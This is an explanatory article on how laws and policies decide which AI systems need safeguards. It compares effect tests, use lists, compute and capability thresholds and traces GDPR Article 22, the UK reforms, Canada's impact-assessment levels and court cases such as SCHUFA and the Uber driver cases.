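# When an AI decision is significant enough to require safeguards

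## What a significance threshold does

A significance threshold is the part of a law or company policy that determines which artificial intelligence (AI) systems must have extra protections. A bank might run two AI programs on every mortgage application. One can reject the application based on the applicant's income and payment history. The other sorts the applicant's scanned payslips, bank statements and identity papers into folders. A mistake by the first program can stop someone from buying a house, while a clerk can fix a mistake by the second by moving a payslip to the right folder.

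European lawmakers have used nearly the same pair as examples. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of an automated decision that significantly affects a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the CJEU (2023), quoted that passage in a judgment about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. In the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* gives software that "classifies incoming documents into categories" as an example of a system whose task is so narrow that it poses only limited risks.

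### Safeguards and triggers

A safeguard is a duty or protection that applies only to some AI. For a person affected by a decision, it may be a notice that software took part, an explanation, or human review. The GDPR's safeguards include a chance to give one's own view and to contest the decision, according to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*. For the developer of a very large model, the safeguard may be a written safety plan or a limit on release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to explain how they would test for and reduce the risk of mass casualties or of more than $500 million in damage.

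Safeguards take time. If a bank had to give the document sorter the same human review as the loan refusal, a clerk would have to check the filing of every page, and the bank might as well sort the papers by hand. Someone who received a notice for every spam-filter verdict and suggested spelling would soon stop reading them, including the one about the mortgage. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that obligations should be proportionate to risk, so that organisations can afford to comply and keep innovating. They note that lawmakers routinely do this outside AI. American businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some recordkeeping duties, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

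A trigger is the condition that decides whether safeguards apply. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value, but many AI triggers contain no number, and "trigger" covers conditions with or without one. People have to be able to tell whether a product meets the trigger. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, points out that companies facing a vague definition may overcomply out of caution, or undercomply by accident and be penalized for it.

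Choosing a trigger is also separate from choosing the safeguards it activates. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger but don't specify the duties that follow, because the same condition could lead to anything from light reporting to strict controls.

### Stakes, contribution and model danger

Words such as "significant" and "high-risk" combine questions that have separate answers: how much is at stake for the person or the public, how much the AI contributes to the outcome, and how dangerous the underlying model could be, regardless of its current use.

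The bank's two programs differ less in stakes than they seem to, because both process the same mortgage application and the applicant could lose the same house. The document sorter is harmless because it has almost no effect on the decision. But if it also labels some files "incomplete" and the bank starts rejecting those files unread, the label becomes enough to get an applicant refused, even though the software hasn't changed.

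The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published worked examples that separate the two in this way. Two of them are chatbots for officials who decide on health or care benefits, and the stakes are much the same in both cases. One answers factual questions about an applicant, such as their age, and the Commission treats it as exempt as long as the official must review the information. The other answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies, and the Commission treats it as high-risk because the answers materially influence the official's decision.

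The AI Act itself does not consistently separate a system's influence on a decision from the harm it could cause. Article 6(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This wording treats having little influence as one way of posing little risk. The recital treats them as separate grounds, so a system may be exempt because it barely influences the decision or because it does not substantially harm the interests that the law protects.

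Model danger comes from a different line of thought. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is concerned with "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is a large model on which others build many products. Because the dangers are possible ones, regulation may have to begin before anyone has used the model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, gave examples of such dangers: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A bank's credit-scoring formula can do none of this but can still prevent someone from buying a house, while a model that could help someone make a weapon may currently be used only to sort payslips.

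### What each trigger attaches to

Lawmakers and companies have set significance thresholds in four main ways. An effect test depends on how seriously a decision affects a person. A use list names in advance the sectors, uses or kinds of decision that require safeguards. A compute threshold is a number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares counting them to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, or on which abilities its developer cannot rule out.

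| Trigger | Object | Main question | When someone can first check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect test | A decision about a person | Stakes | When the decision falls, or in advance for a standard type of decision |
| Use list | The purpose of a system | Stakes, sometimes contribution | Before the system goes on sale |
| Compute threshold | A training run | Model danger, indirectly | Before training, as an estimate |
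| Capability threshold | A model's abilities | Model danger | Once there is a model to test |

The last column matters because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, a duty is hard to impose if the developer should have carried it out before anyone could know that it applied. For example, a developer who crosses a threshold only after release cannot go back and train the model on more carefully chosen data.

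Because these triggers apply to different objects, one product can meet several at once. For example, the bank might buy a lending assistant from a software firm that built it on a large general-purpose model. If the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the AI Act presumes that it has "high impact capabilities" and puts duties on its developer. If the developer's tests show that the model is highly capable at cyberattacks, company policy may also restrict its release. The software firm has duties too, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. (The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties to 2 December 2027.) Each time the assistant rejects an applicant without human involvement, the bank may owe that applicant the protections of Article 22 of the GDPR. If the bank instead bought a document sorter built on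 the same model, the model developer's duties would stay the same, but most of the others would no longer apply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the trigger on the company. They suggest that a law on the most advanced models should cover developers whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of the usual company-level triggers, such as headcount, because small firms can build very capable models and a huge firm in another industry may do little AI work. A threshold for AI spending addresses the second problem better than the first, since a small firm with a capable model could still fall below it.

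### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Each of these triggers relies on something that tends to accompany harm and is easier to observe than harm itself. The link is especially indirect for compute. The Institute for Law & AI describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A proxy can be over-inclusive, catching cases that do not need safeguards, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do.

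An invented example shows how the two trade off. A country has 1,000 AI systems in use. Without safeguards, 100 would do serious harm and 900 would do none, but lawmakers cannot tell from outside which are which. They can choose a broad trigger for safeguards or a narrow one.

| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | 400 | 80 |
| Harmful systems caught | 95 | 60 |
| Harmless systems caught (over-inclusion) | 305 | 20 |
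| Harmful systems missed (under-inclusion) | 5 | 40 |

Suppose safeguards on a harmless system waste €10,000, and each missed harmful system does €50,000 more damage than safeguards on it would have cost. The broad trigger's mistakes then cost €3.3 million (305 × €10,000 plus 5 × €50,000) and the narrow trigger's cost €2.2 million, so the narrow trigger is better even though it misses 40 of the 100 harmful systems. If that extra damage is €200,000 per missed system instead, the broad trigger is better, because its mistakes cost €4.05 million and the narrow trigger's cost €8.2 million.

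Moving from the narrow trigger to the broad one catches 35 more harmful systems but burdens 285 more harmless ones. The two triggers are therefore equally good if missing a harmful system is about eight times as bad as burdening a harmless one (285 ÷ 35 ≈ 8.1). Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still want different triggers if one is thinking of lost mortgages and the other of epidemics.

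The price of the safeguard matters just as much. If the law requires only a short notice that costs €100 per system, the broad trigger is the better choice once a missed system costs a little over €800. This is a good reason to put cheap duties behind a broad trigger and expensive ones behind a narrow trigger, and to doubt that a single threshold is right for all of them. An ineffective safeguard weakens the case for a broad trigger, because there is little point in catching a harmful system if it goes on to do the harm anyway.

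Real lawmakers do not have the table, so they have to guess which mistake they are more likely to make, and their guess can change while they are drafting. The Institute for Law & AI traces this in SB 1047. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. The performance alternative guarded against under-inclusion, in case developers learned to build equally capable models with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped that alternative and required a training cost above $100 million as well as the compute, to avoid over-inclusion if compute became cheap.

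### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a work of legal economics, treats the choice between them largely as a matter of who pays for working out what the law requires, and when. Rules typically cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for judges assessing what they did. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends when they can check their plans against a rule at little cost than when a standard is given content only after they have acted. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats a law's level of detail as separate from when its content is decided. Bluntness comes from a lack of detail, so a long rule with many exceptions can fit cases closely.

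Of the four approaches, the compute threshold is closest to a pure rule, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions it leaves open, such as whether to count the computing used to produce artificial training data, or to count a failed stretch of training twice when the developer restarts it. The effect test is furthest from one, because "significantly affects" has little meaning until a regulator or court interprets it. A use list is mostly a rule, but the AI Act's list includes a standard in its exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision. The Commission's worked examples make that standard somewhat more like a rule.

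Capability thresholds are harder to classify as rules or standards. A minimum score on a named test would be a rule. The wording of Executive Order 14110, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", is closer to a standard, because someone must still decide which tests count and what level of performance is high.

Kaplow's reasoning suggests that rules suit situations that recur often, because the effort of writing a rule is spread across many uses. Lending seems to be such a situation, but it is also where an unclear standard does the least damage, because a bank that loses in court can reopen the file. The position is nearly reversed for a dangerous model. A court ruling after a disaster is of little use, so there is a strong case for deciding the rule's content beforehand, yet this is the area where people know least about what the rule should say.

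Any trigger will be subject to gaming and drift. Gaming is changing a system, its description or its test results to stay outside a trigger without reducing the risk. Drift is a change in what a trigger catches because technology, practice or interpretation has moved. Self-classification means that the regulated organisation itself decides first whether it meets the trigger. The AI Act relies on self-classification. The law firm Freshfields says providers can "self-declare" that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, although they must document their reasoning and register the system. The European Union simplified these duties in 2026 but kept them. Bommasani and colleagues warn, with an earlier New York law in mind, that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, very many may decide that it does not.

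## The case for judging a decision by its effect on the person

Defenders of an effect test argue that if safeguards exist to protect people, the law should judge a decision by its effect on them, whatever the technology or sector. Someone who loses a house because a bank's software refused the mortgage is no better off if the software used a simple formula instead of a neural network. The loss is much the same if a landlord's program turned them away. The Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator until September 2026, takes this view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What is ADM?* (2026), where it tells organisations that a system can fall under the rules without using any AI.

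An effect test can also cover uses that lawmakers did not think to list. For instance, a list would cover one of the ICO's examples only if lawmakers had anticipated an insurer whose software reads drivers' social media posts, infers from the words and tone whether each driver is "safe" or "unsafe", and sets the premium to match.

The same software can also affect two people very differently. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) describe someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans, signs up and falls further into debt. Most people would ignore the same advertisements. Unlike a list with a single entry for "loan advertising", an effect test can treat the two cases differently.

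### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive, adopted in October 1995, turned this into a general right to refuse to be subject to an automated decision that had legal effects for the person or significantly affected them.

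The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept the right as Article 22. It added explicit references to profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. It also added the word "similarly" before "significantly affects". The Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU privacy law, concluded from that word that an effect must now be about as serious as a change in someone's legal position, whereas a lawyer could have argued for a lower threshold under the 1995 wording.

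### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is solely automated, meaning no human had a meaningful part in it, and that has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) notes that the regulation does not define "decision". The ICO reads the word broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. The CJEU has held that even a credit score can be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But the ICO excludes software that merely applies a rule a human has already set. A till that rejects a payment card the shop has chosen not to accept makes no decision, but a lettings platform does if it weighs a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before blocking a lease.

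This exclusion fits poorly with the case for an effect test, because a fixed rule can make someone lose their home just as a statistical model can. The Working Party, by contrast, treats a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an automated decision, although the camera only compares a car's speed with a limit that people chose.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status. The Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, denying child or housing benefit, and refusing entry to a country. The ICO adds tax liabilities, penalties and charges, and sets no minimum amount. This half of the test therefore works much like a rule, and even a small parking penalty counts. If an algorithm charges someone hundreds of euros more than a neighbour, however, that person has to argue that the difference is significant.

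In the EU, the Working Party reads Article 22 as a general prohibition on decisions that meet all the conditions, so it protects even people who have never heard of it and would not know to object. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Necessity is meant to be a demanding test, and an organisation cannot rely on it if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might qualify, because its staff could not realistically read them all.

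An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person contest the decision, give their own view and get a human to intervene. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable protections. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need either explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. Rijo explains that other articles of the GDPR require the organisation to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences.

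### What counts as similarly significant

The 2017 guidelines, which data protection lawyers usually call WP251, remain the fullest official attempt to say what "similarly significant" means. The authorities revised them in February 2018. A decision qualifies if it has the potential to do one of three things:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person
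- at its most extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

The first criterion repeats the word it is supposed to explain. The second adds duration but sets no minimum size, so a permanent but trivial effect could meet it. The Working Party also describes how serious an effect must be in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one place it counts only "serious impactful effects", but in another an effect need only be important enough "to be worthy of attention", which is a much lower threshold.

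The examples are more helpful. Besides the refused credit application, the GDPR mentions recruitment by software without human intervention. The Working Party adds decisions about access to health services and university admission. It also describes a credit card company that lowers the limit of a customer who has repaid every bill, because of the behavior of other people who live in the same area and shop at the same stores.

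Targeted advertising is the hardest case in the guidelines. It usually falls below the threshold. For example, an online fashion shop's advertisement aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region does not affect them as significantly as being refused a loan would. But targeted advertising can cross the threshold depending on how intrusive the profiling is (for example, whether it follows people across websites and devices), what people expect and want, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether the advertiser exploits a known weakness, as the loan advertisements aimed at someone in debt do. Personalised pricing can also cross the threshold if the price is so high that it effectively bars someone from the product.

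These factors make sense, but the guidelines don't specify how to weigh them. For example, an advertiser that tracks people across ten websites to sell them shoes is intrusive but does little harm. The guidelines don't make clear whether intrusiveness alone makes its targeting significant enough to require safeguards.

### The British version

The United Kingdom has kept this test but changed the rules that apply when a decision meets it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's version of the regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a "significant decision" in almost the same words as the European regulation, as one that produces a legal effect for the person or has "a similarly significant effect".

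UK law generally allows software alone to make significant decisions, which EU law bans with three exceptions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the UK's change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change applies from 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. A lender in Paris that wants software alone to refuse loans must first fit within one of the three exceptions. A lender in London can go ahead if it has another lawful basis for using the data and provides the safeguards, which are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data.

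The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 lists nine things for organisations to check when they are unsure whether an effect is significant: the person's finances, employment, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. Most of these could be headings in a use list, but behaviour and choices are much more open-ended. The ICO thinks a video service's film recommendations typically don't have a significant effect, even though they influence what people choose to watch. It thinks an online game probably does have one if it profiles children as they play and offers each child whatever advantages will keep that child playing.

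This guidance is still a draft. The regulator's timetable schedules the final version for "Winter 2026", and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026). On 13 November, the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The Commission must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions under regulations that came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*.

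### Canada's four levels

Both versions of the GDPR use a single threshold for safeguards, so they put losing a home in the same category as receiving a parking penalty. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) instead sorts systems into four levels with increasingly strict requirements. It applies to federal departments, not companies.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. It covers software that summarises an applicant's file for that officer, as well as tools that filter résumés or estimate the probability of fraud. It does not cover spam filters, programs that check whether a form's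 mandatory fields are complete, or programs that apply an age limit fixed by regulation.

A department then fills in a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
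| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The points add up to a raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. The department takes 15% off its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of these mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the level.

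| Level | Impact | Score | Outside expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert |
| III | High | 51–75% | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Required |

Suppose a department builds a tool that recommends whether to approve a benefit, and the tool's raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. To get a deduction, the department needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6. With 61 points the tool stays at Level III, but one more point cuts the raw score by 15% to 76.5, or 45%, which moves the tool down to Level II. The same can happen to any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99.

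The deduction gives departments a reason to take precautions early. But if the tool wrongly turns down an applicant, that person loses the same benefit at either level, so the final score is closer to a measure of remaining risk than of the effect on a person.

Questions about data also carry more points than questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and type of decision, and no points anywhere else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact". Real systems are unlikely to score this way, since software that can seriously harm people usually handles personal data as well. Still, a high level always requires points for something besides harm. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower the level.

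The duties at Level I are light. A tool for managing employment insurance work scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I, and its published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list no requirement for peer review or advance notice to claimants. The French edition, *Résultats de l'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique*, adds that the department needs no special training or approval to operate the system. The department must still publish a plain-language explanation of the main factors behind a decision and how to challenge it. Peer review begins at Level II, under the Government of Canada's guide for reviewers, and the required human involvement increases at the higher levels. Legal consultation, monitoring of outcomes and a way to appeal are among the duties that apply at every level.

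Scores are comparable only within one edition of the questionnaire. Another employment insurance tool ranks claims by how likely a recalculation is to change the payment. It scored 27 points, three fewer than the Level I tool, but its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* place it at Level II, presumably because the maximum score had changed between the two assessments.

### Vagueness and timing

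Because the effect test is a standard, critics complain that it is vague and that its meaning becomes clear only after a decision has caused harm. The Working Party concedes part of this, saying it is difficult to be precise about where the threshold lies.

The complaint about timing is the weaker half of the objection, because most automated decisions come in standard types, and an organisation can judge the type before it switches the software on. A bank, for example, knows that refusing a mortgage matters before it has refused one. The Working Party recommends an impact assessment to organisations that are unsure whether Article 22 covers their plans. Canadian departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use.

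An organisation often cannot know in advance how a decision will affect a particular person. The ICO gives the example of software that freezes a bank account over suspected fraud. Suppose a bank's software does this 10,000 times a year, and 300 customers miss a rent payment as a result. The bank cannot tell beforehand which 300. The ICO advises giving the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation is confident it can tell who will be significantly affected. This makes the law predictable for the bank and protects the 300, but it also extends the safeguards to 9,700 cases that don't require them. Sending a message with a phone number would be cheap enough to justify that, but investigating every freeze might not be.

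Defenders answer the charge of vagueness by saying that guidance and precedent fill in the meaning. In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the ICO says its new guidance clarifies key concepts. The defenders' reply is convincing for ordinary cases. Credit refusals and automated hiring appear as examples in the GDPR, the 2017 guidelines and the British draft of 2026, so a lender would have little excuse for not knowing that refusing credit can count as a significant decision.

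The claim that guidance makes the effect test predictable is less convincing for less clear-cut decisions. A decision that touches one of the ICO's nine areas "may" have a significant effect, so an organisation still has to assess whether it does. The law firm Slaughter and May calls the ICO's draft guidance "relatively dense" and expects businesses to need significant compliance analysis, which a small firm may struggle to afford. British organisations have also had to apply the new articles since February 2026 without final guidance. Each example that a regulator adds makes the effect test more predictable but also a little more like a list of uses, although an unlisted decision can still qualify. Guidance can also be wrong. The Working Party was an advisory body, and only the courts can give an authoritative reading of Article 22.

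## How courts have read the GDPR's test of significant effect

The Court of Justice first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. National courts and regulators have applied the article in cases about phone contracts, taxi drivers and job seekers. In most of them, judges wrote more about who or what made the decision than about how serious its effect was.

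### SCHUFA and the refused loan

A woman known in the proceedings as OQ applied for a loan in Germany, and the lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but said the individual factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

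The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, so OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender then "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is.

In the SCHUFA case, the judges applied three separate conditions, all of which a case must meet: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and its effect must be significant. Under the GDPR, a decision may include "a measure", which the judges considered broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. They dealt with the second condition in one paragraph because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling.

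The judges dealt with significance in two paragraphs. They pointed out that, as the question was worded, the lender draws strongly on the score, and they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. From this they concluded that the score affects the person significantly "at the very least". They did not consider how much OQ wanted to borrow, what she needed the money for, or whether another bank would have lent to her. They also did not use the Working Party's criteria, such as how long an effect lasts.

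The judges in the SCHUFA case had little reason to examine significance further, because the GDPR gives a refused online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The main dispute was over whether SCHUFA or the bank had made the decision. The judgment is therefore mostly about how much an AI output contributes to an outcome, and it offers very little help in deciding how bad an outcome has to be to count as significant.

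The judges treated the score as a decision mainly because people would otherwise be left without some of the GDPR's protections. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might have to give her one, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The restrictions on automated decisions would not apply to the scoring either, so a lender could avoid much of Article 22 by buying its assessments from another company.

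This is a convincing reason to make SCHUFA explain its scores, but less clearly a reason to prohibit them. The same reading of Article 22 leads to both, because the judges confirmed the Working Party's view that the article bans the decisions it covers whether or not anyone objects. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions to the ban, and the Wiesbaden court thought that only a national law could provide it.

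### What Germany did next

The national law in question was Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which sets conditions for using a credit score, such as that the score may not be based on address data alone. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the paragraph regulates only the use of scores, not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German judges but warned that if Paragraph 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and breaching the ban.

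Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill in February 2024 to close this gap. A new Paragraph 37a would have covered creating and using scores, and would have barred companies from basing them on people's names or social media data. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended in early 2025.

In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The order is close to what OQ had asked for in 2018.

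### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next CJEU case involved much less money. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) puts the monthly payment at "a mere EUR 10". That would total €240 over a two-year contract. The commentary adds that CK's credit score was in fact good.

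CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. An Austrian court had found that the company had not told her enough, but she still could not get a proper explanation, and another Austrian court asked the CJEU what she was entitled to. In February 2025 the CJEU held that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). heise online's *ECJ* reports that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

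The Austrian court assumed in its question to the CJEU that CK had been subject to an automated decision. It did not ask whether losing a phone contract costing €10 a month is a significant effect, so it would be a mistake to cite the case as a ruling that it is.

The case is still hard to reconcile with a high threshold. The Working Party said that Article 22 covers only "serious impactful effects", and €10 a month does not seem serious. If the decision to refuse CK does count, it must be significant for some reason other than the amount of money.

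One better explanation is that people need a phone to receive calls from employers and security codes from their bank, so losing access to one matters even if the contract is cheap. Another is that CK's problem was the credit assessment itself, because the next company might buy the same assessment and refuse her too. The two explanations can lead to different results if someone is refused a magazine subscription at €10 a month. Under the first, the refusal would fall below the threshold because nobody needs the magazine. Under the second, it might not, because the same bad assessment could later lead a landlord to refuse the person a flat.

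Regulators have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Austrian regulator found that automated indicators of people's creditworthiness broke the article's rules. It also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that had run automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes. Someone who fails such a check may lose only a visit and a quote, and could call another installer. If that loss is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, the threshold for credit checks is fairly low. But solar panels can be a large purchase, and a customer who needs to pay in instalments is in much the same position as someone applying for a loan.

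### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Significance was much more contested in a group of Dutch cases about drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported the drivers, most of whom were from London. They brought their claims in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and asked how the companies' algorithms assigned rides, set prices and detected fraud.

Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, traces the importance of the significance test to the court of appeal's ruling that the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decision-making applies only to decisions covered by Article 22. A driver who wanted to know how a system worked therefore had to show that it made decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, and that those decisions had a legal or similarly significant effect. Metikoš would prefer a broader right, and points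 out that Austria's data protection authority granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

The district court ruled on the cases in March 2021, and the court of appeal in April 2023. They disagreed about most of the systems that both considered.

| System | District court, 2021 | Court of appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning rides | Drivers had not shown a significant effect | Covered by Article 22 |
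| Detecting fraud or irregularities | Drivers had not shown a significant effect | Fraud probability scores covered |
| Deactivating Uber accounts | Temporary blocks too slight; staff involved in permanent ones | Covered by Article 22 |

The district court decided the claims about ride assignment largely on the evidence. In the Uber case, according to EU Law Analysis (2021), the judges found that drivers had not adequately explained why matching passengers with drivers had a legal or significant effect. In the Ola case, they accepted that several systems, including one that built an "earning profile" of each driver, had some effect on how drivers behaved, but found that the drivers had not proved the effect was significant enough.

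To learn how the ride-assignment system worked, the drivers had to prove how much it affected them, which was difficult without already knowing how it worked. If a driver gets fewer rides this month than last, the cause might be the system, or there might just be fewer passengers.

The drivers did win one important point in 2021, when the district court held that Article 22 covered Ola's automatic deductions from their earnings for rides that its software classified as invalid. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer believed this was the first time a court had found that workers were subject to automated decision-making under Article 22.

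A deduction counted and ride assignment did not, even though ride assignment can cost a driver far more. Suppose Ola deducts €5 from a driver once a month, or €60 a year, and its matching algorithm gives the same driver one fewer €12 ride each day than it otherwise would. Over 250 working days, the driver loses €3,000 in rides, fifty times as much as the deductions. But a deduction of any size easily qualifies as a "legal effect" under Article 22, because it changes what the company owes the driver. The driver has no legal right to the missing rides, and so has to show that losing them is "similarly significant".

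The court of appeal was much more willing to accept this. Lomas (2023) reports in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that Article 22 covered the systems for assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating their accounts. A single airport ride or a price that is €2 too low is rarely significant, so the result makes most sense if a court considers the combined effect of an algorithm's decisions on a driver over months of work.

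Deactivation was the clearest case on the facts. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports that Uber told drivers it had closed their accounts for fraud, and that the closures cost them significant income. The court of appeal also found that Uber's human review was merely symbolic. Uber did not fully comply with the court's order, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court imposed €584,000 in penalty payments in October 2023, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

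Even so, the court of appeal rejected one driver's request, and Metikoš notes that the companies could keep some details of their algorithms secret. But they had to disclose which factors a system took into account and roughly how much weight each carried.

### The €825 million fine

A regulator has since gone further than either Amsterdam court. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling them enough about it. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority (CNIL), Uber's software deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions.

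The reasoning on significance is short. Drivers whose accounts Uber blocks cannot take rides or earn money through the platform, so the decision significantly affects them. PPC Land comments that cutting off someone's earnings meets the threshold "without much argument".

That is surely true of a permanent deactivation. Temporary blocks are harder to judge, and the district court had decided in 2021 that Uber's had no lasting effect and were therefore not significant. The two views are easier to reconcile if the length of the block matters. A driver locked out for an hour when demand is low loses a few euros, but one locked out for two weeks may be unable to pay the rent. If software can impose either block and nobody checks how long it lasts, it is hard to call the software harmless just because most blocks are short.

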